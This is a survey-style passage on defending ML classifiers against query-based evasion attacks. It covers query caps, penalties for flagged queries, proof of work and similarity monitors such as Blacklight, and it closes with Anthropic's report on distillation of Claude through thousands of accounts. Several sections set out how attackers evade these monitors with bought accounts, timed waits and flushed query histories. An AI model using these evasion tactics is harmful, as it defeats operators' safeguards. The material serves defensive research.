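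Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into four existing attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries per image across three tasks, less than half as many as the original, but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many non-flagged queries. A variant with two step sizes did better overall, cutting flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and making 8% fewer non-flagged queries. This was partly because it stopped each search as soon as it had made enough progress.

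The other attacks needed far more extra queries to reduce the number of flagged ones. The 7.3-fold reduction was for OPT, which started with the most flagged queries of any attack in the table. Its new version made 686 flagged queries, but about 350 times as many non-flagged ones as the original version, or roughly 1.7 million per image. Among attacks that limit the overall change to the image, a version of HopSkipJump made the fewest flagged queries. It reduced them by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that attacks requiring this many queries are probably impractical unless a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one.

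They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of them flagged, and the new version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If a platform closed an account after seven violations, the original attack would use up 25 accounts per picture and the new one 12. The changes to the pictures were noticeable because a real service accepts only whole-number colour values, so the attack cannot make its steps as small as in the laboratory.

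### When ordinary queries have a price too

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that these attacks treat non-flagged queries as free. In their example, an attacker on X (formerly Twitter) loses an account after ten violations and needs a new one after 2,400 posts in a day. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million non-flagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, and the non-flagged queries about 400.

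The figures in Debenedetti and colleagues' paper are less lopsided. They imply about 610 flagged queries and 1.1 million others per image, or 61 accounts for the flagged queries and roughly 470 for the rest. But they lead to the same conclusion, that an attack designed to avoid bans would use most of its accounts to get around the daily cap.

Salmani and colleagues solve this by adjusting the search to the ratio between the two costs. If a blocked payment costs three times as much as an accepted one, the thief first tries $256, a quarter of the way up the range. If the filter accepts it, the thief tries $448, a quarter of the way from $256 to $1,024. If the filter blocks it, the thief tries $64. When the costs are equal, this method is the same as binary search, and as the cost of a block grows, it becomes more like going up one step at a time. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, binary search cost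 about 2.5 times as much as this method.

They made a similar change to the other part of these attacks, the random sampling near the boundary. Their method samples around a point slightly further into the accepted side, so the detector flags fewer samples, and gives the rarer flagged results more weight in the calculation. Together, the two changes improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%. The experiments again used images, but they suggest that an attacker who knows a platform's penalties can plan around them with moderate effort.

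### Are a few hundred rejections too many?

Eykholt and colleagues call the work on flagged queries a promising first step, but argue that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. Besides closing the account, an alerted defender can temporarily make the detector more sensitive, tighten the rate limits or have a person investigate. Even a defense that fails to stop the attack gains time for these responses.

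The objection is convincing for attacks on images if the defender can link the rejections to one attacker. Spread over 12 accounts, the 79 flagged queries in the test on the commercial detector are no more than seven per account, and each account on its own might belong to a careless user. A later section covers what an attacker pays for those accounts.

A limit on rejected queries is harder to apply to malware, where an attack that needs only seven to twenty queries never produces hundreds of rejections. But nearly all of those queries are flagged. REPLICANT averages 7.4 queries, so a rule that closed an account after seven rejections would make it use up roughly one account per sample. A cap of 500 requests a day would hardly affect the attack.

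The egg-dropping approach is also less useful to a malware author. It depends on moving in small steps from an accepted sample towards the one the attacker wants, and there may be no working programs halfway between a calculator and ransomware. Debenedetti and colleagues add that attacks using scores usually start from the original sample and would be "blatantly non-stealthy" against a service that penalised rejected queries. DroidBreaker uses scores in this way.

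A penalty for flagged queries only makes sense where malicious submissions are unwelcome. An app store, email gateway or payment processor can treat repeated rejections as a bad sign. But VirusTotal exists so that people can submit suspicious files, and an analyst who uploads malware all day is using it as intended. The commercial image detector had the same problem because its customers pay it to check pornographic images, so it charged the same for every query whatever the answer.

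### Paying with computing time

A service can also make each query take more computing time for the user. Under a proof-of-work scheme, the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives the answer to its query. Typically, it must find a number that, combined with the query, produces a hash beginning with a set number of zero bits. The only way to find one is by trial and error, but the service can check a solution with a single calculation. Each additional zero bit required doubles the average work.

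A computer that makes a million attempts per second would take about one second on average to find a hash with 20 leading zero bits. This would add about 28 hours of computing to copying a detector with 100,000 queries, but only 20 seconds to an evasion attack with twenty queries. Requiring 27 zero bits would raise the time per query to more than two minutes, which would probably make ordinary users give up, and the evasion attack would still finish in about 45 minutes.

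Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022 to make the puzzle harder when a query reveals more information about the model. Users with ordinary queries would get easy puzzles, while someone whose queries covered the model systematically would get harder ones. They designed this for model extraction, where the extra computation can add up over many thousands of queries. An evasion attack that succeeds after eight queries leaves little time for the difficulty to rise, so the scheme would do little to slow it unless the service made the first few puzzles hard for everyone.

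Proof of work uses up the user's electricity, battery life and time, and the service earns nothing from it. A puzzle that takes a second on a desktop computer may take several seconds on an old phone, and much less than a second on hardware built for such calculations. A criminal who controls a network of infected computers can have them solve the puzzles while their owners pay for the electricity.

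A fee covers some of the provider's costs, and it is harder for an attacker to shift onto strangers without a stolen card. But a small fee per query, like an easy puzzle, burdens heavy legitimate users more than an attacker who needs only a few queries. At 10 cents a query, a twenty-query attack would cost $2, while a company that scanned 10,000 files a day would pay $1,000 a day.

### The burden on heavy legitimate users

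Daily caps affect honest organisations well before they affect a patient attacker. A company whose 1,000 computers each came across one new file a day would need at least twice VirusTotal's free daily quota to look them up. It could not use the free service anyway, because VirusTotal bars the public API from commercial products and from business workflows that contribute no new files. An attacker who uploads twenty variants of a new file would technically meet the condition about contributing new files.

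According to *How can I have access to a higher quota?*, VirusTotal will consider additional quota for honeypots (decoy systems that collect malware by letting criminals attack them) and other projects that supply it with samples. It advises operators with fewer files to look up each file's hash before uploading it, to upload everything before asking for any results, and to wait 30 to 60 seconds after reaching the limit. Looking up hashes first saves honest users many uploads because other people have often submitted the same file.

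Attackers could also exploit exceptions to query limits. If an account can earn a higher quota by supplying hundreds of new files a day, an attacker could try to pass as a honeypot operator, so the provider has to check who runs the account.

Penalties for flagged queries can hurt legitimate customers who submit many files. Suppose a business submits 10,000 harmless files a day to a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector would wrongly flag about ten of them, and a rule that closed accounts after seven flagged queries would shut the business out on the first day. The service could protect this customer by penalising the share of flagged queries instead of their number. But an attacker could then keep the share low by submitting harmless files between the malicious ones, though this would use up more of the daily cap.

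A small software developer whose installer is wrongly flagged is harder to protect. The developer keeps changing and resubmitting the installer until the detector accepts it, so every submission is a near-copy of the last and all but the final one are flagged. The service can't distinguish this developer from a malware author by the number or share of rejections, so it would have to examine the files' contents or identify who is submitting them.

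## Detecting probing by the similarity of queries

Unlike a rate limit, stateful detection checks the content of queries, so it can recognise a series of near-copies, whether they come from a malware author or from the developer with the wrongly flagged installer. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and all the results in this section are for images. A later section covers monitors for malware scanners.

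### The parts of a similarity monitor

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the parts that such a defense adds to an ordinary classifier. A query passes through them as follows:

1. A feature extractor reduces the query to a shorter description, such as a row of numbers or a set of hashes.
2. A similarity measure compares this description with those in the query store, the memory of past queries, and finds the closest match or matches. The system also adds the new description to the store.
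3. If the match is closer than a set threshold, the system records a collision and takes an action, such as refusing to answer or banning the account. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual.

The feature extractor is the hardest part to design. It has to give near-copies almost the same description, which an ordinary file hash does not do, while still distinguishing unrelated queries.

This method assumes that an attacker's queries resemble one another and that legitimate users' queries seldom do. There is good evidence for the first assumption for images. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested AdvDA) found that consecutive queries in an attack were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary photographs picked at random. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the service, because users may well send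 several pictures of the same object or frames from one video, which are much closer together than random photographs.

### A learned measure of distance

In their 2019 defense, Chen and colleagues decided against comparing images value by value, because a barely visible change can still put an image far from the original by that measure. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If an attacker brightens each value by 5% of its range, the straight-line distance from the original is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, although a person might barely notice the difference.

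Chen and colleagues instead trained a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers. They trained it on two kinds of pairs. A matching pair was an image and an altered copy of it, for example one that they had rotated or brightened. A non-matching pair was two different images. The training minimised a contrastive loss:

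loss = *d*(matching)² + max(0, *m*² − *d*(non-matching)²)

Here *d* is the distance between the encodings of the two images in a pair, and *m* is a margin, set at √10. A matching pair at a distance of 2 adds 4 to the loss, so training pulls the two encodings together. A non-matching pair at the same distance adds 10 − 4 = 6, so training pushes them apart. At a distance of 4, a non-matching pair adds nothing because it is beyond the margin.

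When a new query arrives, the system finds the *k* closest queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below the threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack. Averaging over many neighbours keeps one or two chance resemblances from setting off an alarm. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone submitted them all in random order.

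They chose *k* = 50. A larger *k* allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to space queries further apart, but the benefit levels off at about 50. However, the system cannot flag anything until an account has made 50 queries.

When the system detects probing, it clears the account's stored queries and bans the account. It can delay the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection.

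Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that query versions of the same image thousands of times. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the NES attack needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a system that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Whether this stops an attacker depends on what a new account costs, which the next section covers.

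Waiting for 50 queries would be too slow against malware attacks such as REPLICANT and DroidBreaker, which usually succeed within ten. A defender could choose a smaller *k*, but would then have to lower the threshold to avoid extra false positives.

### Fingerprints made of hashes

Blacklight keeps a single store for all users, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. It also needs only one earlier query for a match. To search such a large store quickly, it describes each image with 50 hashes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it works like this:

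1. It reduces each of the 3,072 values, which run from 0 to 255, to one of six levels. Each level is 50 wide, so 100 and 103 end up on the same level. This step is called quantization.
2. It lays the rows of the image end to end and takes overlapping windows of 20 values, moving along by one value each time. This gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 windows.
3. It hashes each window together with a salt, a secret random value that prevents an attacker from computing the same hashes.
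4. It sorts the hashes in numerical order and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint. Hashes look random, so this amounts to a random sample of the windows, but the same image always produces the same sample.
5. It rejects the query if any stored fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes.

The version published in 2022 uses a salt in the first step as well. It shifts each value by a secret amount before quantization, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the boundaries between levels.

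If an attacker slightly changes a single colour value, the value will probably stay on the same level and the fingerprint won't change. If the value does move to another level, it affects at most 20 windows, because each value lies in no more than 20 of them. At least 3,033 of the 3,053 hashes therefore stay the same. Each of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint has at most a 0.7% chance of changing, so on average the fingerprint loses at most about a third of one hash this way. One of the new hashes may also displace an old one from the top 50. The two fingerprints will still usually share 49 or 50 hashes, and 26 are enough for a collision.

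Li and colleagues also worked out an upper limit on the chance of a collision when more of the image changes. It equals the chance that, if you pick 50 windows at random, more than 25 of them are unchanged. For an image of this size, the formula gives the following results:

| Windows changed, out of 3,053 | Unchanged hashes expected among 50 | Upper limit on the chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
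| 20 | 49.7 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 33.6 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 25.4 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 17.2 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | Almost 0% |

Li and colleagues measured rates close to this limit when they ran Blacklight on real images. Blacklight therefore detects almost every query that leaves two-thirds of the windows intact and almost none that leave only one-third intact.

### What Blacklight caught

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks and four image tasks, from handwritten digits to photographs. It detected every attack, usually after two to six queries. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, an average of 19 to 48 queries depending on the task. The next table compares Blacklight with the scheme from 2019 on small colour images. The last two columns show how often an attacker who continued after each ban or rejection still succeeded within 100,000 queries.

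| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 scheme | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Queries until detection, 2019 scheme | Queries until detection, Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 scheme | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 | 97% | 0% |
| NES, using labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 54 | 28 | 82% | 0% |
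| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 53 | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 52 | 6 | 100% | 0% |

The 2019 scheme clears its memory after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. That may be enough to stop an attacker if banned accounts are expensive to replace, but an attacker who can replace them for almost nothing will keep querying.

Li and colleagues chose to reject queries rather than ban users because an honest user flagged by mistake loses only one answer, whereas a ban would be a heavy penalty. However, rejection only works if the system catches nearly all of the attacker's queries, since the attacker learns from every query the system misses. They also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this would take more computation, and the system might reveal a correct answer by mistake.

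The final version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to eight attacks, using 500 to 1,000 starting images for each task. Again, no attack succeeded. Blacklight detected seven of the attacks within nine queries on average, and the eighth, the Boundary Attack, within 50.

The store can't grow forever, so the defender has to empty it from time to time, perhaps once a day. An attacker who knows this can stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. In the 2020 tests, the fastest attack needed an average of 1,092 resets to succeed this way, which would take about three years with daily resets.

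This estimate depends on how many answers the attack needs. The fastest attack made 1,125 queries over those 1,092 resets, or about one a day. At the same pace, a malware attack that needed only ten answers would take less than two weeks.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how Blacklight would cope with such short attacks. They imitated attacks that need far fewer queries by picking evenly spaced queries from the recorded attacks. When they kept 50 queries per attack, Blacklight detected at least 89% of each type of attack. With ten, it detected 91% to 100% for three of the five types, but only 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for the label-only version of NES. The shortened attacks were not working attacks, and a real attack that succeeded in ten queries might take larger or smaller steps.

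In 2023, Feng and colleagues raised attackers' success rates against Blacklight and three similar defenses from close to zero to almost 100%, so the claim that Blacklight stops every attack is out of date. A later section explains their attacks.

### A perceptual hash

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) also keeps one store for all users and rejects queries that collide, but it describes each image with a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay similar when an image still looks much the same. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), PIHA blurs the image slightly and keeps only the hue, discarding brightness and the strength of the colours. It then adds up the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. Changes to a few pixels tend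 to disappear in a block's total, and brightening the whole image should have little effect.

| | 2019 scheme | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query store | One per account | One for all users | One for all users |
| Description of a query | 256 numbers from a trained encoder | 50 hashes of short windows | Perceptual hash of colour blocks |
| Comparison | Mean distance to the 50 closest queries | Closest query | Closest query |
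| Action | Ban the account | Reject the query | Reject the query |

Later designs have changed how queries are described more than the principle of detection. *AdvQDet* (2024), for example, also judges a query by its similarity to the closest stored query.

A perceptual hash may mistake two different photographs of one object for copies. When Li and colleagues replaced their own fingerprints with dhash, a common perceptual hash, it wrongly flagged more than 10% of ordinary photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and 67% of video frames. They did not test PIHA.

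### Catching more attackers means flagging more honest users

A defender who loosens the similarity threshold catches attackers whose queries are further apart, but also flags more honest users. Hooda and colleagues tried to establish a limit on how well any defense of this type can work.

They started with a simple model in which a query is a list of numbers and the feature extractor rounds each one to the nearest whole number. Legitimate queries lie close to whole numbers, each near a different one. The attacker takes a legitimate query and adds random noise with a standard deviation of *β*. The system flags a query if it rounds to the same result as an earlier one. If each query consists of a single number, the detection rate can be no higher than

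1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/*β*)) × (1 − *α*)

where *α* is the false positive rate and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The first bracket is the chance that the noise is greater than 0.5 in either direction, which is enough to move a query from one whole number to the point where it rounds to another.

| Noise *β* | Highest detection rate if *α* is 0.1% | Highest detection rate if *α* is 10% |
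|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

Accepting more false positives raises the limit, but the attacker's noise affects it much more. With *β* at 0.5, flagging a hundred times as many honest users would raise the limit by only three percentage points.

Hooda and colleagues then extended the result to other feature extractors. They assumed that the extractor stretches or shrinks distances within fixed bounds, so that the distance between two descriptions is always between *K*_L and *K*_U times the distance between the original queries. The attacker again adds normally distributed noise, *δ*. Their limit can be written as

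detection rate ≤ P(‖*δ*‖ ≤ *R*), where *R* = (*K*_U/*K*_L) × *M*/(1 − *α*)

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the overall size of the attacker's change, *M* is the average distance between two legitimate queries, and *α* is the chance that two legitimate queries collide. A larger *R* allows a higher detection rate. Monitoring is easier on a service whose users send very different queries, because *M* is larger.

If the ratio *K*_U/*K*_L equals 1, the extractor only rescales distances, so comparing descriptions is no better than comparing the original images. A higher ratio allows the extractor to shrink the changes attackers tend to make and stretch the differences between unrelated images. But it does not guarantee good features, because such an extractor could also do the reverse.

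Hooda and colleagues estimated that PIHA has a higher ratio than Blacklight on large photographs, and PIHA did detect more attack queries at the same false positive rate. However, the theory fits these two systems only roughly, because it assumes that any change in an image changes its description, while both systems are designed to ignore some small changes.

The limit is also too loose for an operator to use for predicting results. *K*_U can't be smaller than *K*_L, and 1 − *α* can't be greater than 1, so *R* is never smaller than *M*. The formula therefore restricts the defender only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the difference between two unrelated images. In Li and colleagues' measurements, attack steps were 20 to 380 times smaller than that difference, so the limit is practically 100%.

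Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off in experiments with up to a million images, varying the threshold for Blacklight and PIHA. In every setting, catching more attack queries meant flagging more legitimate ones, and noisier attack queries were harder to catch. Noise also makes the attacker's estimate of which way to move the image less accurate.

### How often honest users collide

The false positive rate of a shared store rises with its size, because a new query can collide with any stored query. If the store holds a million queries, keeping the rate below 0.1% requires that fewer than about one in a billion pairs of legitimate queries collide.

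At Blacklight's usual threshold of 25 matching hashes, its false positive rate stayed below 0.1% on all four standard image collections. When Li and colleagues tested it on 80,000 Flickr images for each of 20 search terms, the rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". They had removed duplicates first, but users of a real service often submit the same popular image, and every exact copy would cause a collision. An operator could probably exempt exact copies, since an attacker learns nothing new by submitting the same image twice.

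The consequence of a false positive matters as much as the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a user who submitted 1,000 unrelated images would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, assuming independent errors. Blacklight would reject about one of that user's queries, whereas the 2019 scheme would ban the account.

Camera footage causes much more trouble. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. With its standard settings, Blacklight caught 97% of the attack queries on small images and 91% on large ones. But 31% of the queries it flagged in the small-image tests and 42% in the large-image tests were harmless, and most of these were camera stills. (The 31% and 42% are shares of flagged queries, so they can't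 be compared with the false positive rates above.) When the researchers tuned Blacklight until it no longer flagged harmless queries, it caught only 67% of the attack queries on small images and 54% on large ones.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this sort of error to comparing a new query with one stored query at a time, because two harmless queries can be similar by chance. Lee and colleagues suggest also checking any series of similar queries for a trend in the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend, while scores for camera stills should go up and down without one. With this check, their system caught almost every attack query, and the share of flagged queries that were harmless fell to zero on small images and 6% on large ones.

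The second check needs at least 15 similar queries, and on average the system took 20 queries to identify an attack on small images and 45 on large ones. Most of the malware attacks described earlier would have finished by then. The check also would not help the developer with the flagged installer, whose scores would fall from one version to the next as an attacker's would.

### Memory, lookup time and privacy

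Descriptions take up little space. The 256 numbers in the 2019 scheme need two bytes each, and Blacklight's 50 hashes need 32 bytes each. The table compares these storage needs with those of whole, uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| What the store keeps | Size per query | Size for a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, 2019 scheme | 512 bytes | 0.5 GB |
| Fingerprint, Blacklight | 1,600 bytes | 1.6 GB |
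| Whole image | 150,528 bytes | 151 GB |

Chen and colleagues calculated that a user who made 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 GB of storage, which would have cost the provider about $0.14 a month in 2019. Even a very large service could afford such storage for all its users. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. At that volume, one day of Blacklight's fingerprints would take up 480 GB, not counting the index needed to search them.

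Searching the stored queries is harder. According to Li and colleagues, comparing one photograph value by value with a million others took 23 minutes on a server with a six-core processor. The 2019 scheme is faster because its descriptions are short, but it still compares each new query with every stored one. This is manageable for one account's queries, but with a million small images in a single store, the search took about 240 times as long as the classification.

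Blacklight avoids most of these comparisons with an index that lists, for each hash, the stored queries that contain it. The system looks up the new query's 50 hashes and finds the stored query that appears most often. The search time hardly depends on how many fingerprints are stored, and it was a few milliseconds with 100,000.

The store is also a record of what people have submitted. Chen and colleagues kept encodings partly to avoid holding users' images, but an encoding can still reveal something about the original. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) cites studies that inferred the kind of object in an image from its NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. A similar study of Microsoft's PhotoDNA found that its hashes resisted such inference.

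Blacklight's hashes should be harder to reverse, since each covers only a short window and includes a secret salt. But anyone who stole both the store and the salts could check whether a particular image had been submitted, using the same comparison the defense makes. Blacklight doesn't need to record who sent a query, which reduces what a thief could learn. Emptying the store every day also limits what a thief could find, but it lets a patient attacker continue the next day without having new queries compared with earlier ones.

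## Spreading queries over many accounts

The 2019 scheme keeps a separate history for each account, and most query caps also apply per account. An attacker who opens another account gets a new allowance and an empty history, so the strength of the protection depends on how much an account costs.

### How many accounts an attack uses up

Suppose a service bans an account after *k* queries, and an attack needs *n* queries. The attacker makes *k* queries from the first account, loses it, and carries on from a second one. The ban doesn't undo any progress, because the attacker keeps all the answers. The attack therefore uses up about

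accounts = *n*/*k*, rounded up

Feng and colleagues ran six attacks on images against the 2019 scheme. The scheme needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything, so *k* is about 50. Each attack succeeded in at least 98% of attempts. The table compares the rule with the measured average number of accounts.

| Attack | Answer used | Queries | *n*/50, rounded up | Accounts measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
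| Square | Score | 67 | 2 | 2 |
| SurFree | Label | 146 | 3 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 680 | 14 | 14 |
| NES | Score | 861 | 18 | 18 |
| QEBA | Label | 948 | 19 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 1,063 | 22 | 21 |

These figures include about 50 queries and one account that the attacker spends on finding out how the service reacts to probing.

The rule also fits the original tests by Chen and colleagues, where it predicts 295 accounts for the Boundary Attack and they counted 288 detections. The drop from 288 accounts to 14 is partly because Feng and colleagues set this attack an easier task. They accepted any wrong label, while Chen and colleagues required a particular one. A malware author also has the easier task, since "benign" is the only wrong label for a malicious file.

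Delaying a ban to hide which query triggered it increases *k*. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the service waits to ban an account until its query count reaches the next power of two, an attacker might need only half as many accounts. If the service instead allows at most 10% more queries before the ban, their most effective attack still needs 88 accounts, down from 97.

If *n* is smaller than *k*, as it usually is for malware attacks such as REPLICANT, the attack finishes before the first ban. The attacker could probably use the same account for the next sample, because variants of a different program wouldn't closely resemble the earlier ones.

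### What an account costs

Many services ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Some vendors keep large banks of SIM cards to receive these codes and sell the verifications to people opening fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which lists daily prices for such verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the index, one verification typically costs around 50 cents.

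Prices vary widely by country. The next table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last three columns show these prices multiplied by the number of accounts for SurFree, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack of 2019.

| Country | One verification | 3 accounts | 21 accounts | 288 accounts |
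|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.24 | $1.68 | $23 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.30 | $2.10 | $29 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.78 | $5.46 | $75 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $9.72 | $68.04 | $933 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $14.79 | $103.53 | $1,420 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. But a service benefits from those prices only if it requires local phone numbers, because otherwise the attacker can buy from the cheapest country.

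Vendors of phone verifications have reason to cover small services too. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular ones such as Facebook and Telegram, and sales for the rest are extra profit. If a malware scanner required a phone number, verification for it would probably be cheap to buy.

When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, each successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms recognise and block. A service that also blocks them can raise the price somewhat, because the attacker then needs numbers from physical SIM cards.

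With a ban after seven violations, the 25 accounts per picture in Debenedetti and colleagues' test on a commercial image detector would cost $6.50 at the US price, and the 12 for the stealthier attack would cost $3.12. REPLICANT would need one account per malware sample, at about 26 cents.

The index covers only phone verification, but Chen and colleagues also mention credit cards and account fees as possible costs of opening an account. *SecuritySnack*, a survey by the security company DomainTools of shops that sell ready-made accounts, gives some idea of the prices for accounts that are harder to obtain. One shop advertises "high trust" accounts for placing Google ads at £5 to €300. Another sells TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. Buyers may not get what these shops advertise, but the listings suggest that stricter checks raise the price of accounts without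 ending sales.

A 21-account attack would cost $1,000 if each account cost about $48. A malware attack that uses one account per sample would cost $1,000 per sample only if each account cost $1,000, which few honest customers would pay.

### Waiting instead of buying

An attacker with only one account can wait for the monitor to delete earlier queries. Chen and colleagues considered a hypothetical attacker who knows in advance which queries would trigger a detection. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker can wait 100 hours before each of those queries. Their most effective attack triggers 97 detections, so the waiting would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. With ten accounts the attacker could finish in about six weeks, and with 97 the attacker wouldn't need to wait.

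If the service instead stores an account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push the old ones out by submitting 10,000 random images. At the price Chen and colleagues used, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this costs $15 each time and about $1,500 for the whole attack, compared with $20 on an undefended service. The $1,500 estimate only holds if a new account costs at least $15, because otherwise the attacker would buy new accounts instead. At 26 cents each, 97 accounts cost about $25.

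### One query store for all users

An attacker can't hide similar queries by spreading them over many accounts if the detector stores queries from all accounts together, as Blacklight does. The attacker may still want extra accounts to get around a query cap.

The choice of store also affects which response makes sense:

| | Ban the account | Refuse the query |
|---|---|---|
| One store per account | The attack uses up about *n*/*k* accounts | The attacker switches accounts and keeps the old ones for other samples |
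| One store for all users | Almost every query can cost the attacker an account, but an honest user can lose one by resembling a stranger | Switching accounts doesn't help, and an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses one answer |

When each account has its own store, refusing queries is the weaker option because the attacker doesn't have to replace the accounts. IIoT-SDA, a malware monitor for industrial devices that Feng and colleagues also tested, keeps a store per account and refuses queries.

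A shared store produces more chance matches between queries from unrelated users. Feng and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million small images. If every pair of images were equally likely to match, that would mean roughly one match per 500 million pairs. A new query would then have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of matching anything in an account's history of 1,000 queries, but a 2% chance in a shared store of ten million. These figures are only a rough guide, because some kinds of image resemble each other more than others. When Feng and colleagues loosened the similarity threshold to catch more attacks, the false positive rate on the same images rose to 0.9%.

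Keeping everyone's queries in one store also creates a privacy problem, even if nobody steals the store. Feng and colleagues point out that a monitor's refusals reveal information about stored queries. If a service refuses the first query from a new account, the sender can infer that someone else recently submitted something similar. A person who had obtained a confidential document could use this to check whether its owner had sent it to the scanner. With a separate store for each account, a refusal only reveals information about the sender's own queries.

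A user could also block someone else's query on purpose. For example, a rival with a copy of a company's new installer could change a few bytes and submit it first. The company's own file would then collide with the rival's, and the service would refuse it until the store is emptied. Feng and colleagues used the same effect in a preliminary test to identify the type of store, since a shared store will reject an image that another account has already submitted. They did not measure the harm to other users.

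Exempting exact copies from refusal wouldn't prevent this, because the rival submits a near-copy. The service could require several collisions before refusing a query, but the rival could submit several near-copies, and a real attacker would get a few more answers. The service could also check whether the same person controls two accounts when their queries collide.

Even a shared store covers only one service. Card thieves, for example, can spread their guesses over many merchants, as a later section explains.

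### Finding accounts that belong together

If a service can tell which accounts belong to the same person, it can combine their histories without comparing every customer with every other. It can look for shared payment cards, devices or network addresses, and for accounts that are active at the same times. Each of these signals can also link honest users:

| Signal | Honest users who may share it | What it costs an attacker to avoid it |
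|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Employees using a company card | A separate card for each account |
| Device | A family or a public library | More devices, or fake device identifiers |
| Network address | An office or a university | Access to many addresses |
| Timing | Companies that scan files every night | Slower or less regular queries |

An attacker can fairly easily avoid using the same network address for every account. The vendors in the University of Cambridge study also route customers' traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from. Getting many payment cards may be harder, though stolen ones would work.

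Linking can make a whole group of accounts count as one in the *n*/*k* rule. Suppose an attacker buys 20 accounts with one card. If the service combines their query histories and bans all 20 when its monitor flags one, the attacker gets only about *k* queries in total. To get 20 × *k* queries, the attacker would need 20 sets of cards, devices and addresses that the service cannot connect.

Wrongly linking accounts can also do more damage than wrongly banning one account, since it could shut out a whole office. A cautious service might combine accounts' query histories when it has one weak sign of a link, such as a shared address, and ban the group only when it has several.

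### Copying AI models through thousands of accounts

AI companies have published some of the largest account counts in their reports on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

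| Company accused | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it linked or traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use; request metadata pointed to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; the timing fitted the company's published product plans |

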